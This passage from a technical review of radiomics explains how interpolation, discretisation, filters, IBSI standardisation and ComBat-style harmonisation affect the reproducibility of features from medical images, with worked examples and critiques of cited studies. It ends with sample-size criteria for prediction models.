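Software fills the new grid by interpolation, estimating each brightness value from the old voxels around it. Halfway between voxels with values of 10 and 30, linear interpolation gives 20, which neither voxel had. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest value, which adds no new values but leaves blocky edges. Spline interpolation fits a smooth curve through several voxels. The *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026) lists all three methods, plus cubic interpolation, as options in this free radiomics program. When software turns 5 mm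 slices into 1 mm slices, about four in five of the new slices lie between the original ones, so the choice of method can matter a lot.

In July 2026, Corral Fontecha, Miranda Bautista and colleagues published *Physically Aware Radiomics Without Interpolation*, which proposes a way to avoid interpolation. They modified PyRadiomics, a widely used free program, so that it leaves brightness values unchanged and uses the voxel dimensions in the texture calculations. For features based on pairs of neighbours, the program handles each direction separately and weights the results to allow for the voxels' shape. For features that compare a voxel with its surroundings, it gives closer neighbours more weight. For features based on runs or patches of equal brightness, it divides each voxel into small cubes with the same value to measure the runs and patches in physical units. This division is very similar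 to nearest-neighbour interpolation, and neither creates new brightness values.

The team computed 196 features for 685 lung nodules on CT and 209 breast cancers on MRI. It processed each scan in four ways: using the original voxels and ignoring their shape, resampling them to 1 mm cubes, applying the new method, and, as a control, falsely labelling the original voxels as 1 mm cubes. Compared with the original voxels, the median ICC was about 0.95 for resampling and 0.998 for the new method, so the new method changes most features very little. This agreement doesn't show that the new values are better, because the original-voxel values ignore voxel shape.

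The prediction results are no more conclusive. On 46 lung nodules from a separate collection, a logistic regression model distinguished malignant from benign with an AUC of 0.616 using the new method and 0.465 after resampling. But the original voxels and the falsely labelled ones also gave 0.616. Voxel spacing evidently did not affect how well the model's only two features predicted malignancy, so the test could not have shown an advantage over ignoring voxel shape. On 63 breast cancers, the falsely labelled voxels gave the best results and the new method often gave the worst.

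The CT result is some evidence against routine resampling, but 46 nodules is a very small sample. The experiment also can't show whether the new method makes features more reproducible between scanners, because all four versions came from the same scan. Testing this would require applying the method to the same patients scanned with thick and thin slices, since slice thickness caused most of the loss of reproducibility in Meyer and colleagues' study of liver tumours.

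### Discretisation and the texture of four voxels

Discretisation gives every brightness value in a bin the same grey level. Many texture features then come from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often each pair of levels occurs side by side. The entry p(i,j) is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the first voxel has level i and the second has level j. One feature of this matrix is its contrast:

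contrast = sum over all i and j of p(i,j) (i − j)²

Contrast is 0 if all neighbours have the same level. It squares the difference in level between neighbours, so one large jump in brightness raises it more than several small ones.

Suppose four voxels in a row have the values 10, 30, 50 and 70. With bins 25 wide, starting at 0, the first voxel has level 1, the second has level 2, and the last two have level 3. The row is now 1, 2, 3, 3, and its neighbouring pairs are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–3. If the software counts each pair in both directions, as most programs do, there are six counts, and the matrix is:

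| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

Four of the six counts are for levels that differ by 1, and the other two are for equal levels, so the contrast is 4/6, or 0.67.

With bins 10 wide, the levels are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each neighbouring pair now differs by two levels, so the contrast is 2², or 4. The tissue is the same, but the feature is six times as large. In general, halving the bin width roughly quadruples the contrast, so a threshold a model learned with one width does not work with another.

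Fixing the number of bins instead makes their width depend on the range of values. If four bins cover the range from 10 to 70, the levels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the contrast is 1. A much more uniform row, with values of 10, 12, 14 and 16, would also have a contrast of 1. Losing this difference discards real information on CT, where brightness has a physical unit. On ordinary MRI, fixing the number of bins can be an advantage, because multiplying all the values by an arbitrary factor no longer changes the result.

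The number of bins can be misleading without the range they cover. Schmidt and colleagues used 400 bins but spread them over the same range, −1,000 to 3,000 HU, for every organ. Each bin was therefore 10 HU wide, and an organ whose values spanned 100 HU would have used only about ten of them.

An unsuitable bin width can make texture features almost meaningless. Lin and colleagues describe normalising each CT image by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then using bins 25 units wide. Normalised values are rarely more than a few units from 0, so nearly every voxel would fall into one or two bins, and the texture features would describe little besides the size and shape of the outline. The team may have multiplied the normalised values by some factor first, but they don't report this in their methods section.

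Readers can agree closely on a feature's value even when that value depends on the bin width. Mitoi and colleagues repeated their analysis with three bin widths, the largest four times the smallest, and the median ICC between readers stayed between 0.962 and 0.972. Each comparison used the same bin width for both readers' outlines, so this agreement does not show whether feature values changed with the width. Both readers could get a contrast of 0.67 with one width and 4 with another.

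### Filters

Most filters in radiomics work by convolution. Software slides a small set of weights across the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, and adds the results. With weights of 1, −2 and 1, the row 10, 30, 50, 70 gives 0 at both middle voxels (10 − 60 + 50 and 30 − 100 + 70), because the brightness rises evenly. The row 10, 10, 70, 70 gives 60 and −60, revealing the edge in the middle.

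A team must choose a filter's type, size and direction, and programs may apply the same settings differently. Whybra, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2024), in *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative*, show that the filtered image of a lung tumour changes visibly if a program applies a filter size of 2 in voxels instead of millimetres, or swaps the directions in which a wavelet filter detects edges. The features computed from the image also change.

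Some features are also unsuitable for certain filters. Filters that pick out edges or fine detail produce an image with an average close to 0. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by that average, so if two programs both get a standard deviation of 10 but averages of 0.01 and 0.02, they report 1,000 and 500. Whybra and colleagues advise against using such features with these filters.

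### A standard for the calculations

Programs once differed so often that a published feature value meant little without the original software. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) set out to fix this by having programmers compute the same features from the same images until their results agreed. *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* (Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues, 2020) describes the first part of this work, in which twenty-five teams each used their own software.

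The teams began with a digital phantom, an artificial image of 80 voxels, 74 of them in the region of interest. It needed no resampling or other processing, so any disagreement had to come from the feature calculations. The list of 174 features produced 487 values because texture features can be computed in several ways. For each value, the organisers took the most common answer as a provisional reference. They also calculated the exact answers by hand for all but the shape features, so they did not have to rely on agreement alone.

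At first, for 77% of the values, fewer than three teams matched the provisional reference. Teams had, for example, interpreted names or represented the region of interest differently. About every four weeks, the organisers sent out the results, the teams corrected their programs, and the organisers clarified the definitions.

Next, 15 teams computed features from a CT scan of a patient with lung cancer, using a supplied outline. They processed the image with five prescribed combinations of settings, which gave 1,347 values in all. When the organisers stopped in March 2019, two and a half years after the first results, at least six teams agreed on 95% of the phantom values and 91% of the CT values. The organisers counted 169 of the 174 features as standardised. Four of the other five depend on fitting a tilted box or an ellipsoid tightly around the tumour, which requires complex algorithms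 that the teams could not standardise.

Finally, nine teams tested their programs on CT, PET and MRI scans of 51 patients with soft-tissue sarcoma. Between 164 and 166 features, depending on the type of scan, had excellent agreement, meaning that the lower end of the ICC's confidence interval was above 0.90. The organisers had first removed any feature for which a team's program did not match the CT reference values. The test therefore shows that programs which agree on one patient also agree on others, but not how closely unchecked programs agree.

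Whybra and colleagues ran the second part, on filters, from 2020 to 2022. Fifteen teams filtered artificial images, such as a checkerboard and nested spheres, and agreed on the result for 33 of 36 filter settings. Eleven teams then computed 18 intensity features from a chest CT scan with 22 combinations of settings, and agreed on 323 of the 396 values. All but one of the other 73 values involved Riesz transformations, a rarely used type of filter that too few teams had programmed. Finally, on the same 51 patients with sarcoma, 458 of 486 features were reproducible across nine teams, this time with a lower limit of 0.75.

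This second part standardised intensity features from filtered images but not texture features, which Whybra and colleagues consider too abstract to interpret after filtering. Many models use texture features from filtered images anyway. The 107 features in the breast cancer study comprise 14 shape, 18 intensity and 75 texture features. Adding intensity and texture features from the eight filtered images that a three-dimensional wavelet filter normally produces would bring the total to 851. Of these, 600 would be texture features from filtered images, for which the initiative has no reference values.

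Whybra and colleagues said the initiative would next provide standards for preparing images for deep learning. No results from this third part seem to have appeared by December 2026.

### Programs that follow the standard can still disagree

In *Evaluating feature extraction reproducibility across image biomarker standardization initiative‐compliant radiomics platforms* (2025), Shin, Sheen and colleagues used the digital phantom to test three programs they describe as compliant with the standard. LIFEx came within 1% of the reference value for all 108 features it computed, CERR for 154 of 172, and PyRadiomics for 90 of 120. Concordance between programs was above 0.999 for the features they shared. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because with only one phantom, concordance must have been calculated across different features, as in Tu and colleagues' study of lung-like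 foam.

Some of the differences were deliberate. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and the standard subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0. PyRadiomics doesn't, so its values are always 3 higher. Programs also differ in how they combine the co-occurrence matrices for different directions. According to Shin and colleagues, LIFEx merges them into one matrix before computing a feature, whereas PyRadiomics computes the feature for each direction and averages the results. This makes little difference to contrast, which is a weighted sum of the matrix entries, but it can change nonlinear features such as entropy.

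Shin and colleagues found that all three programs computed only 64 of 215 features. This count is probably too low. They report that only PyRadiomics computes features based on the size of uniform patches, but Bortolotto, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *CT and MRI radiomic features of lung cancer (NSCLC)*, obtained such features from LIFEx. Shin and colleagues may have missed some matches where programs use different names for the same feature.

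Bortolotto and colleagues compared LIFEx and PyRadiomics on real tumours, using a CT and an MRI scan from each of 35 patients with lung cancer. They computed 66 features that both programs offer. The table shows the share of features with an ICC of at least 0.90 between the two programs.

| Voxels | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 86% | 91% |
| Resampled by each program | 80% | 56% |
| Resampled once, before either program | 89% | 88% |

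The programs' feature values agreed well on MRI until each program did its own resampling, even though both had the same target voxel size. They may have interpolated differently, in which case their settings were not the same. When the team resampled the images once with separate software and gave both programs the result, most of the disagreement disappeared. A few features disagreed whatever the team did, including inverse variance, which is calculated from the co-occurrence matrix.

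Compliant programs should therefore give the same value for a standardised feature if the image, the outline and all the settings are the same. A hospital can check this by running its software on the initiative's test images, and would be wise to repeat the check after an update, because Whybra and colleagues warn that changes to a program can break its compliance.

Zwanenburg and colleagues decided against recommending general settings in the standard, partly because the best settings probably depend on the type of scan and the disease, and partly because there was too little evidence. Two programs with different settings could therefore report contrasts of 0.67 and 4 for the same four voxels while both complying with the standard.

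The standard also cannot make a patient's feature values the same on another scanner. If the second scanner produces a noisier image, a compliant program will correctly compute different texture values from it. The 2025 review *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)* therefore treats the standard as a complement to separate rules for how hospitals acquire and reconstruct scans.

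## Harmonising features across scanners and hospitals

Carré, Battistella and colleagues (2022), in *AutoComBat*, distinguish three points at which harmonisation can reduce batch effects: image acquisition, image processing and feature adjustment.

### Agreeing on a scan protocol

PET has the best-developed shared standards. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine's EARL programme covers how hospitals acquire, process and interpret PET scans. Mali, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Making Radiomics More Reproducible across Scanner and Imaging Protocol Variations*, cite a study by Pfaehler in which reconstructing images to this standard harmonised a wide selection of radiomic features. They knew of no comparable guidelines for MRI. UCHealth, an American health system, cut its number of MRI protocols from 168 to 66, which still leaves a lot of variety within one organisation.

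Most radiomics studies use existing scans, which a shared protocol can't change. Carré and colleagues add that such a protocol would not remove the differences between manufacturers. A study that used a single scanner would avoid those differences but struggle to recruit enough patients. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Image harmonization*, a review of methods for brain scans, that even one scanner changes over time through software and hardware upgrades.

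### How ComBat works

ComBat corrects the features after software has computed them, so it also works on old scans. It models each feature value as a sum of several parts:

y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

- **y** is the measured value of one feature in one patient.
- **α** is the overall average of that feature.
- **X** contains facts about the patient whose effects ComBat should preserve, such as age and sex. These are called covariates.
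- **β** is how much the feature changes with each covariate.
- **γ** is the additive batch effect, or how far the patient's batch shifts the feature up or down. A batch is usually a hospital, a scanner or a scan setting.
- **δ** is the multiplicative batch effect, or how much the batch widens or narrows the feature's spread.
- **ε** is what remains, including the patient's individual biology and random measurement error.

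ComBat estimates α and β for each feature, and γ and δ for each feature in each batch. The corrected value is:

y* = (y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ

Suppose a texture feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at hospital A, and a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 at hospital B. Both hospitals treat the same mix of patients, and there are no covariates. For simplicity, let the common scale lie halfway between the two, with a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 3. A value of 12 at A and a value of 20 at B are each one standard deviation above their hospital's mean, so both become 13 + 3, or 16.

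The formula gives the same answer. Here α is 13, γ for hospital B is 3, and δ is 4/3 because B's spread is 4/3 of the common spread. The corrected value is (20 − 13 − 3) / (4/3) + 13 = 16.

With few patients in a batch, its mean and spread are uncertain. ComBat therefore pools information across features, a technique called empirical Bayes. It first puts all the features on one scale, then moves each feature's estimated shift towards the average shift of all features in that batch. Da-ano, Lucia and colleagues (2021), in *A transfer learning approach to facilitate ComBat-based harmonization of multicentre radiomic features*, give the formula:

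γ* = (n τ² γ̂ + δ² γ̄) / (n τ² + δ²)

Here n is the number of patients in the batch, γ̂ is the shift estimated from this feature alone, γ̄ is the average shift across features, and τ² measures how much the shifts vary between features. Suppose γ̂ is 1.2, γ̄ is 0.4, τ² is 0.25 and δ² is 1. With 4 patients, the pooled estimate is 0.8, halfway between γ̄ and γ̂. With 40 patients, it is 1.13, close to γ̂. ComBat pools the estimates of spread in a similar way.

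Pooling assumes that a batch affects different features in similar ways. This is questionable in radiomics, because a noisier image can raise one texture feature and lower another. But when the shifts vary a lot, τ² is large and the formula gives the average less weight.

### When the hospital and the disease go together

Now suppose that the scanners at A and B measure the feature identically, and the mean is higher at B because B treats sicker patients. The calculation is the same, so a value of 20 at B still becomes 16, and the mean at each hospital still becomes 13. ComBat has removed a difference between the hospitals that reflected how sick their patients were.

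Statisticians call this confounding. The batch and the disease vary together, so we can't tell from the feature values alone which one caused the difference. Adding disease severity to the covariates helps if each hospital has both mild and severe cases, because ComBat can then estimate its effect by comparing patients within a hospital. If A had only mild cases and B only severe ones, no calculation could separate β from γ. Scanning the same people at both hospitals would separate them, since the disease would be the same in both scans, but few collections of old scans include these "traveling subjects", as Hu and colleagues call them.

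Using the outcome that the model should predict as a covariate creates a further problem. The corrected value contains Xβ, so correcting a new patient's features would require knowing that patient's outcome in advance.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured both problems with brain MRI from healthy people. For one age-prediction test, they took 200 people from each of four sites, with a different age range at each. For one sex-prediction test, they took 95% of the women from one of two sites. They also ran both tests with ages and sexes balanced across sites.

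| Harmonisation | Age error, confounded | Age error, balanced | Sex AUC, confounded | Sex AUC, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 years | 6.3 years | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ComBat, outcome not protected | 15.9 years | 6.0 years | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| ComBat, outcome protected using test labels | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 0.97 | 0.92 |

When age was not protected, ComBat removed so much information about it that the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Protecting age seemed to reduce the prediction error by about two years compared with the raw data, but only because the method used the true ages of the test subjects. When the sites were balanced, harmonisation barely improved the predictions.

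Nieto and colleagues propose an alternative called PrettYharmonize. For a yes-or-no outcome, it harmonises each test patient's features twice, once assuming the answer is yes and once assuming it is no. One model makes a prediction from each version, and a second model combines the predictions. In the confounded test, PrettYharmonize predicted age with an error of 4.1 years without using the true ages. Some of this gain may come from the site labels, because each site had its own age range, so knowing the site narrows down a person's age. That part of the gain would disappear at a hospital with patients of all ages.

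Leaving confounded data unharmonised isn't safe either. In simulated datasets where only site effects were linked to the outcome, a model trained on the raw data reached 75% to 83% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) because it had learned to recognise the sites. PrettYharmonize reduced this to between 52% and 59%. A more dependable solution is to collect data from patients with and without the outcome at every hospital.

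### Variants of ComBat

Standard ComBat moves every hospital's data to an average scale that matches none of the hospitals' own scales. This can produce impossible values, such as a negative volume or negative tracer uptake. M-ComBat instead moves all the data to the scale of one chosen hospital, whose own values stay unchanged. With hospital A as the reference, the value of 20 at hospital B would become 12.

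To handle uncertain estimates, B-ComBat draws 1,000 random samples from the data with replacement, estimates the corrections for each, and averages them. Da-ano, Masson and colleagues (2020), in *Performance comparison of modified ComBat for harmonization of radiomic features*, tested both variants and their combination on data from patients with cervical cancer at three hospitals and laryngeal cancer at five. Every version improved every model. For a random forest predicting whether cervical cancer would return locally, balanced accuracy rose from 79% to 84% with standard ComBat and to 89% with the combined version.

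The largest gain was for laryngeal cancer, where one model went from 27% to 69%, but this is less impressive than it looks. The scans varied too much to use hospitals as batches, so the team grouped patients with similar feature values, trained on one group and tested on the other. This split made the two groups very different, so a model trained on raw values from one was bound to struggle on the other. The test group also had only six patients who did not respond to treatment.

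Scans can differ in several ways at once, such as manufacturer, kernel and use of contrast agent. Nested ComBat corrects for these differences one after another. Horng, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized ComBat harmonization methods for radiomic features with multi-modal distributions*, tested it on two collections of lung CT scans, using two feature programs. It performed about as well as standard ComBat, but neither always worked well. In one combination of collection and program, 20% of features differed between manufacturers before correction, 51% after standard ComBat and 38% after nested ComBat.

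Horng and colleagues attribute ComBat's poor performance to features whose values form two peaks, because ComBat assumes a single bell-shaped distribution. Their second method uses a two-peaked feature to divide the scans into two groups, corrects for the group, and then corrects for a known scan setting. This usually left fewer differences than standard ComBat. But the two peaks could also represent two kinds of disease, and the method would then remove information that a model needs. None of the versions clearly improved predictions of survival.

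AutoComBat is for datasets where nobody knows which scans belong to the same batch. It groups scans by the settings recorded in the image files, by measures of image quality such as noise, or by both. Carré and colleagues tested it on MRI from 232 patients with brain tumours. Hospital is a poor choice of batch in this collection, since the contrast-enhanced scans from one hospital came from at least seven scanner models.

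In healthy white matter, which should look similar in everyone, the results varied with the type of image. On contrast-enhanced images, AutoComBat based on image quality made 75% of features significantly less variable, compared with 68% for ordinary ComBat and 82% for simply normalising the images. On another type of MRI, the same version of AutoComBat improved only 8% of features, while ordinary ComBat improved 79%. No method was consistently best at distinguishing high-grade from low-grade tumours either. Hospital and tumour grade were also confounded in that test, because several hospitals had contributed only one of the two tumour types.

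Hu and colleagues list further variants of ComBat. CovBat also aligns how features vary together, longitudinal ComBat handles repeated scans of the same patient, and distributed ComBat lets hospitals share summary statistics instead of patient data.

### How many patients a batch needs

Following earlier work, Carré and colleagues set a minimum of five patients per batch. This is very low because the mean of five values has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, so the correction can introduce a large error. With 25 patients, the standard error is 0.2. Pooling across features can reduce but not eliminate the error.

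Leguy, Mallet and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scale radiomics in pelvic MRI for endometriosis subtyping*, cite a recommendation of 20 to 30 patients per site. Their dataset had 51 women, and many of its scanner or site groups contained only one to ten. With one set of features, the AUC on test patients was 0.80 without ComBat and 0.68 with it. This doesn't show that ComBat did harm, because the test set had only five women with the condition and five without, and the gap amounts to a different ranking for three of the 25 possible pairs of one woman from each group. However, patient groups formed from ovarian features were still strongly associated with scan site after ComBat.

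A large dataset improves ComBat's estimates, but the result is easy to overrate. *Investigation of ComBat Harmonization on Radiomic and Deep Features* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined liver and spleen features in MRI from 3,629 patients. Before ComBat, 68% of the features differed significantly across manufacturers and magnet strengths, and afterwards none did. This was almost certain in advance, because ComBat equalises the batch averages and the tests compare averages. Plots of the whole distributions showed that ComBat aligned one spleen feature poorly. That feature had two peaks on the Philips scanners with stronger magnets, which had supplied only 12 scans.

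### Why the test patients must stay out of the correction

If a team fits ComBat before setting the test patients aside, those patients help determine the mean and spread of their batch, so information about them leaks into the corrected values of the training patients. The correction also fits the test patients better than it would fit new ones. Each test patient has more influence on the correction when the batch is small.

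Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, measured this leak in simulations and in brain scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites. They compared fitting ComBat to everyone with fitting it only to the training data in each round of cross-validation. In a simulation of 36 sites with 25 people each, the error in predicted age was 7.3 years with the leak, but 8.1 years in people kept out entirely. With 250 people per site, the two errors were almost equal.

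The leak had less effect in the real scans. Across all ages, the error in predicting age from the thickness of the brain's outer layer was 7.35 years with the leak and 7.55 without it. In children, predictions were slightly worse with the leak.

The leak had a larger effect on how successful the harmonisation appeared. Marzi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the site from the features, which is a tougher test than comparing averages. For cortical thickness in children from 11 sites, its balanced accuracy was 45% on raw data, 9% (chance level) after the leaky correction, and 13% after the proper one. With proper fitting, the site effect shrank in all eight comparisons but vanished in only one.

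The age-prediction results may still be too optimistic even without this leak. The researchers included age among the covariates, so correcting a test subject's features appears to have required that person's true age, which is the second problem that Nieto and colleagues describe. So besides being fitted on the training data, the correction must not require the outcome.

### Removing the batch effect without improving the prediction

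Developers usually choose a batch variable by convention, most often the hospital or manufacturer. Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, propose ParsiComBat, a method that chooses it from the data. ParsiComBat ranks the recorded scan settings by how strongly the features differ between them and discards redundant ones. It then runs ComBat with various sequences of up to three settings and scores each sequence, giving 90% of the weight to how much of the batch effect is removed and 10% to how well the correlations between features are preserved. If no score is high enough, it leaves the data unchanged.

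The team first tested ParsiComBat on artificial batch effects. They took patients scanned under similar conditions, divided them at random into three batches, and multiplied the features by a different factor in each. ParsiComBat had to distinguish the true batch variable from two decoys. It succeeded in 92.9% of 17,500 trials, and correctly left the features unchanged in 99.2% of 3,500 trials without a batch effect. In nearly all its failures, it made no correction.

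These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the team chose the method's settings using the same trials. Real scanners also alter features in more complex ways than multiplying them all by the same factor. The method rarely detected weak effects, and many effects in the real data were weak.

The real data were CT scans of 422 patients with lung cancer and MRI scans of 980 patients with breast cancer. The team compared ParsiComBat with four alternatives and measured the remaining batch effect with kBET, which tests whether patients with similar features come from the same mix of batches as the whole dataset. A score of 0 means the batches are fully mixed, and higher scores mean a larger batch effect.

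| Correction | Lung CT | Breast MRI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.680 |
| ComBat for manufacturer | 0.176 | 0.395 |
| ComBat for every usable setting | 0.021 | 0.265 |
| AutoComBat | 0.050 | 0.478 |
| ParsiComBat | 0.032 | 0.325 |

On CT, ParsiComBat corrected only for the reconstruction kernel, and this worked almost as well as correcting for six settings in turn. Correcting for manufacturer, the conventional choice, left more than half of the batch effect. On MRI, ParsiComBat selected slice thickness and manufacturer for correction. No method removed the whole batch effect on MRI, and differences between magnet strengths barely shrank.

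The team then built models that combined radiomic features with clinical data, fitting each correction on training patients only. The lung models predicted cancer stage and death within two years. The breast model predicted whether chemotherapy before surgery would eliminate the tumour. The team also tested the breast model on three other patient groups (Duke, ISPY1 and NACT). The table shows the AUCs.

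| Correction | Lung: stage | Lung: survival | Breast: same group | Breast: Duke | Breast: ISPY1 | Breast: NACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Manufacturer | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Every usable setting | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| AutoComBat | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| ParsiComBat | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

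ParsiComBat did not differ significantly from any alternative, including no correction. For the breast model in its own group, the confidence interval for the change from raw features ran from −0.042 to +0.007, which practically rules out a useful gain. The external results are less certain. In NACT, only 11 of the 64 patients had the outcome, and the interval ran from −0.062 to +0.111.

Lozano-Montoya and colleagues suggest three reasons: the models used only 3 to 11 radiomic features, the batch effects may have had little to do with the outcomes, and a correction learned from one group can't remove scanner differences that occur only in another. The third matters most for the external tests, which measure how a model performs when nobody has estimated a correction for the new hospitals.

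The team also scored the models on two measures that depend on a decision threshold, including balanced accuracy, and reached the same conclusion. It did not check calibration, or whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a hospital scans all its patients on the same machine, adding a constant to one of their features may hardly change how the model ranks them, but it can shift all their predicted risks. Harmonisation could therefore make predicted risks more accurate without raising the AUC.

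The results conflict with the consistent gains that Da-ano and colleagues reported in 2020. The newer study deserves more weight on whether harmonisation improves ranking, because it had many more patients and kept the test patients out of the correction. Harmonisation could still help when a large batch effect in a feature that the model relies on would otherwise ruin its predictions.

### Changing the image instead

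ComBat adjusts one number per feature, so it can't repair noise in one corner of a scan. Neural networks can alter the image itself before feature extraction. Many of those used for this are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network changes a scan to resemble those from a target scanner and a second learns to distinguish the changed scans from real ones. Training continues until the second network can no longer do this reliably.

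Some GANs need pairs of images of the same patient in both styles. These pairs are easy to obtain for different CT kernels, because a hospital can reconstruct the same X-ray measurements twice, but harder to obtain for different scanners. A variant called CycleGAN works without pairs. It converts an image to the other style and back, and learns to recover the original. If the images come from two hospitals that treat different diseases, CycleGAN could learn to change the signs of disease along with the style, much as ComBat does with confounded data.

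Images that look alike can have different features. In *Harmonizing CT scanner acquisition variability in an anthropomorphic phantom*, Mali, Mohammadian Rad and colleagues (2025) scanned a phantom 30 times on one scanner. The phantom was made by printing a patient's CT images on paper with an iodine solution, and it contained normal liver, cysts, a benign blood-vessel tumour and a metastasis. They reconstructed the scans in eight ways, varying the algorithm, kernel and slice thickness, then trained GANs to convert seven of the versions to the eighth.

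The converted images looked more alike, and the features' average concordance rose by 8%. But the features did 4.3% worse on a paired test of stability, and their average AUC for telling the tissues apart fell by 2.6%. ComBat raised concordance by 32%, stability by 5% and the AUC by 15%.

However, the comparison was unfair to the GANs. The team ran ComBat separately for each tissue, which required tissue labels, and then used the AUC to measure how well the features distinguished those same tissues. Those labels wouldn't be available for a real patient. The experiment gives some evidence that ComBat is the better method, but stronger evidence that good-looking images can have worse features.

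Other experiments have had more success with neural networks. In *Enhancing Radiomics Reproducibility* (2024), a network made features from abdominal CT more reproducible, both in the original data and in scans from elsewhere. The researchers measured features in small circles within normal organs, blood vessels, muscle and air, so the result doesn't show whether the network preserves tumour texture.

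The benefit of harmonisation also depends on the quality of the original image. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* (2025) compared CT scans with various doses and kernels against a reference. Without harmonisation, the average concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was 0.97 for intensity features and 0.50 for texture features. For scans with a sharp kernel and a tenth of the dose, the CCC for texture was only 0.04. Neural networks raised the intensity features of these scans to good agreement. BM3D, a conventional noise filter, reduced the agreement of intensity features in some scans where it had already been good. A hospital that applies one filter to every scan could therefore improve some features and worsen others.

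Image enhancement can also create a batch effect. Some PET scanners now come with networks that sharpen images, and *Deep learning image enhancement algorithms in PET/CT imaging* (2025) found that these networks significantly changed a large proportion of radiomic features, though more than 80% of the features matched those of the image type the networks imitate. If a hospital switched on such a network halfway through a study, its earlier and later patients would belong to different batches.

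Researchers are moving from GANs to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps and are more stable to train. Most methods still apply one transformation to the whole image, although noise and blur vary within an image. *RA-CMF* (2026) proposes a network that picks out regions and refines them separately.

### One patient from an unfamiliar scanner

Suppose the man with the lung tumour is scanned at a hospital that had no part in building the model, and a texture feature has a value of 20. That value could be high because of his tumour or because of the scanner. ComBat can't estimate γ and δ for the new scanner, because one value isn't enough to calculate a mean and a spread.

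Features from a new patient are much easier to harmonise if the patient comes from a known hospital. Da-ano and colleagues' 2021 method stores the corrections from earlier patients and applies them to later ones. In 189 patients with cervical cancer, a random forest had an AUC of 0.84 without harmonisation, 0.90 with stored corrections and 0.91 when the team harmonised all patients together. The stored corrections remain valid only while the scanner and its settings stay the same. Da-ano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct way to harmonise features from a patient at a new hospital.

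AutoComBat is a partial solution because it can assign a scan from an unknown hospital to the group with the most similar settings or image quality. But Carré and colleagues tested it only on hospitals that were also in the training data. Neuroharmony, a method for brain scans mentioned by Hu and colleagues, predicts the corrections for an unseen scanner from measures of image quality. Both methods assume that scans with similar settings or quality also have similar batch effects. An image-level network can process a single scan, but it has learned only from the kinds of image in its training data.

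The safest option is for the new hospital to estimate a correction from scans of perhaps 20 to 30 of its own patients before it uses the model. These patients would need to be about as ill as the model's original patients, or the correction would remove real differences between the two groups. A small hospital might take a year or more to find that many patients with the right kind of tumour, and would have to start again after replacing its scanner.

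## Building models from few patients and many features

In a study with 1,000 features and 150 patients, some features would correlate with the outcome by chance, even if every scan came from the same machine and the software measured every feature perfectly.

### How noise passes for signal

If a team tests 1,000 features of pure noise and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05, it will keep 50 on average, since each has a 5% chance of passing. Many radiomic features nearly duplicate one another, so they tend to pass or fail together. This doesn't change the average, but one team may keep ten and another 200.

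These matches can look impressive. In 40 patients, half of whom had the event, the best of 1,000 independent noise features would have an AUC of about 0.8. In 200 patients, it would have an AUC of about 0.64. A model that combined the ten best features would usually have an even higher AUC in the patients used to choose them but only about 0.5 in new patients, which is called overfitting.

A stricter test removes most of the noise features but also many useful ones. Dividing the cut-off by the number of features gives 0.00005, and a noise feature then passes in only about one study in 20. With 150 patients, half of whom had the event, a feature would need an AUC of about 0.69 to pass, and many useful features are weaker than that. Having more patients or starting with fewer features would help with both problems.

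### How many patients are enough

The traditional rule asks for ten events per predictor, where the events are the patients who had the outcome. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Overlooked and underpowered*, caution against it because it comes from simulations of how well a study estimates each predictor's effect, which is a different matter from how well a model predicts. They prefer three criteria that the statistician Richard Riley and colleagues developed for outcomes with two possible values:

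- **Little overfitting.** When the model meets new patients, the effects of its predictors should need to shrink by no more than 10%.
- **An honest fit.** The model's apparent R², a measure of how much of the outcome it explains, should exceed the R² corrected for overfitting by no more than 0.05.
- **A precise average.** The study should estimate the overall risk of the event to within 5 percentage points.

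The third criterion depends only on how common the event is. If half the patients have it, the study needs (1.96/0.05)² × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 385 patients, however few predictors it uses. The first also depends on the number of predictors, k, and on how well they predict:

n = k / [ (S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S) ]

Here S is 0.9, which allows 10% shrinkage, and R² is the Cox–Snell version. Suppose a model has 14 predictors and half the patients have the event. If its AUC is 0.76, R² is about 0.2 and the model needs about 560 patients. If its AUC is only 0.66, R² is about 0.08 and the model needs about 1,500 patients.

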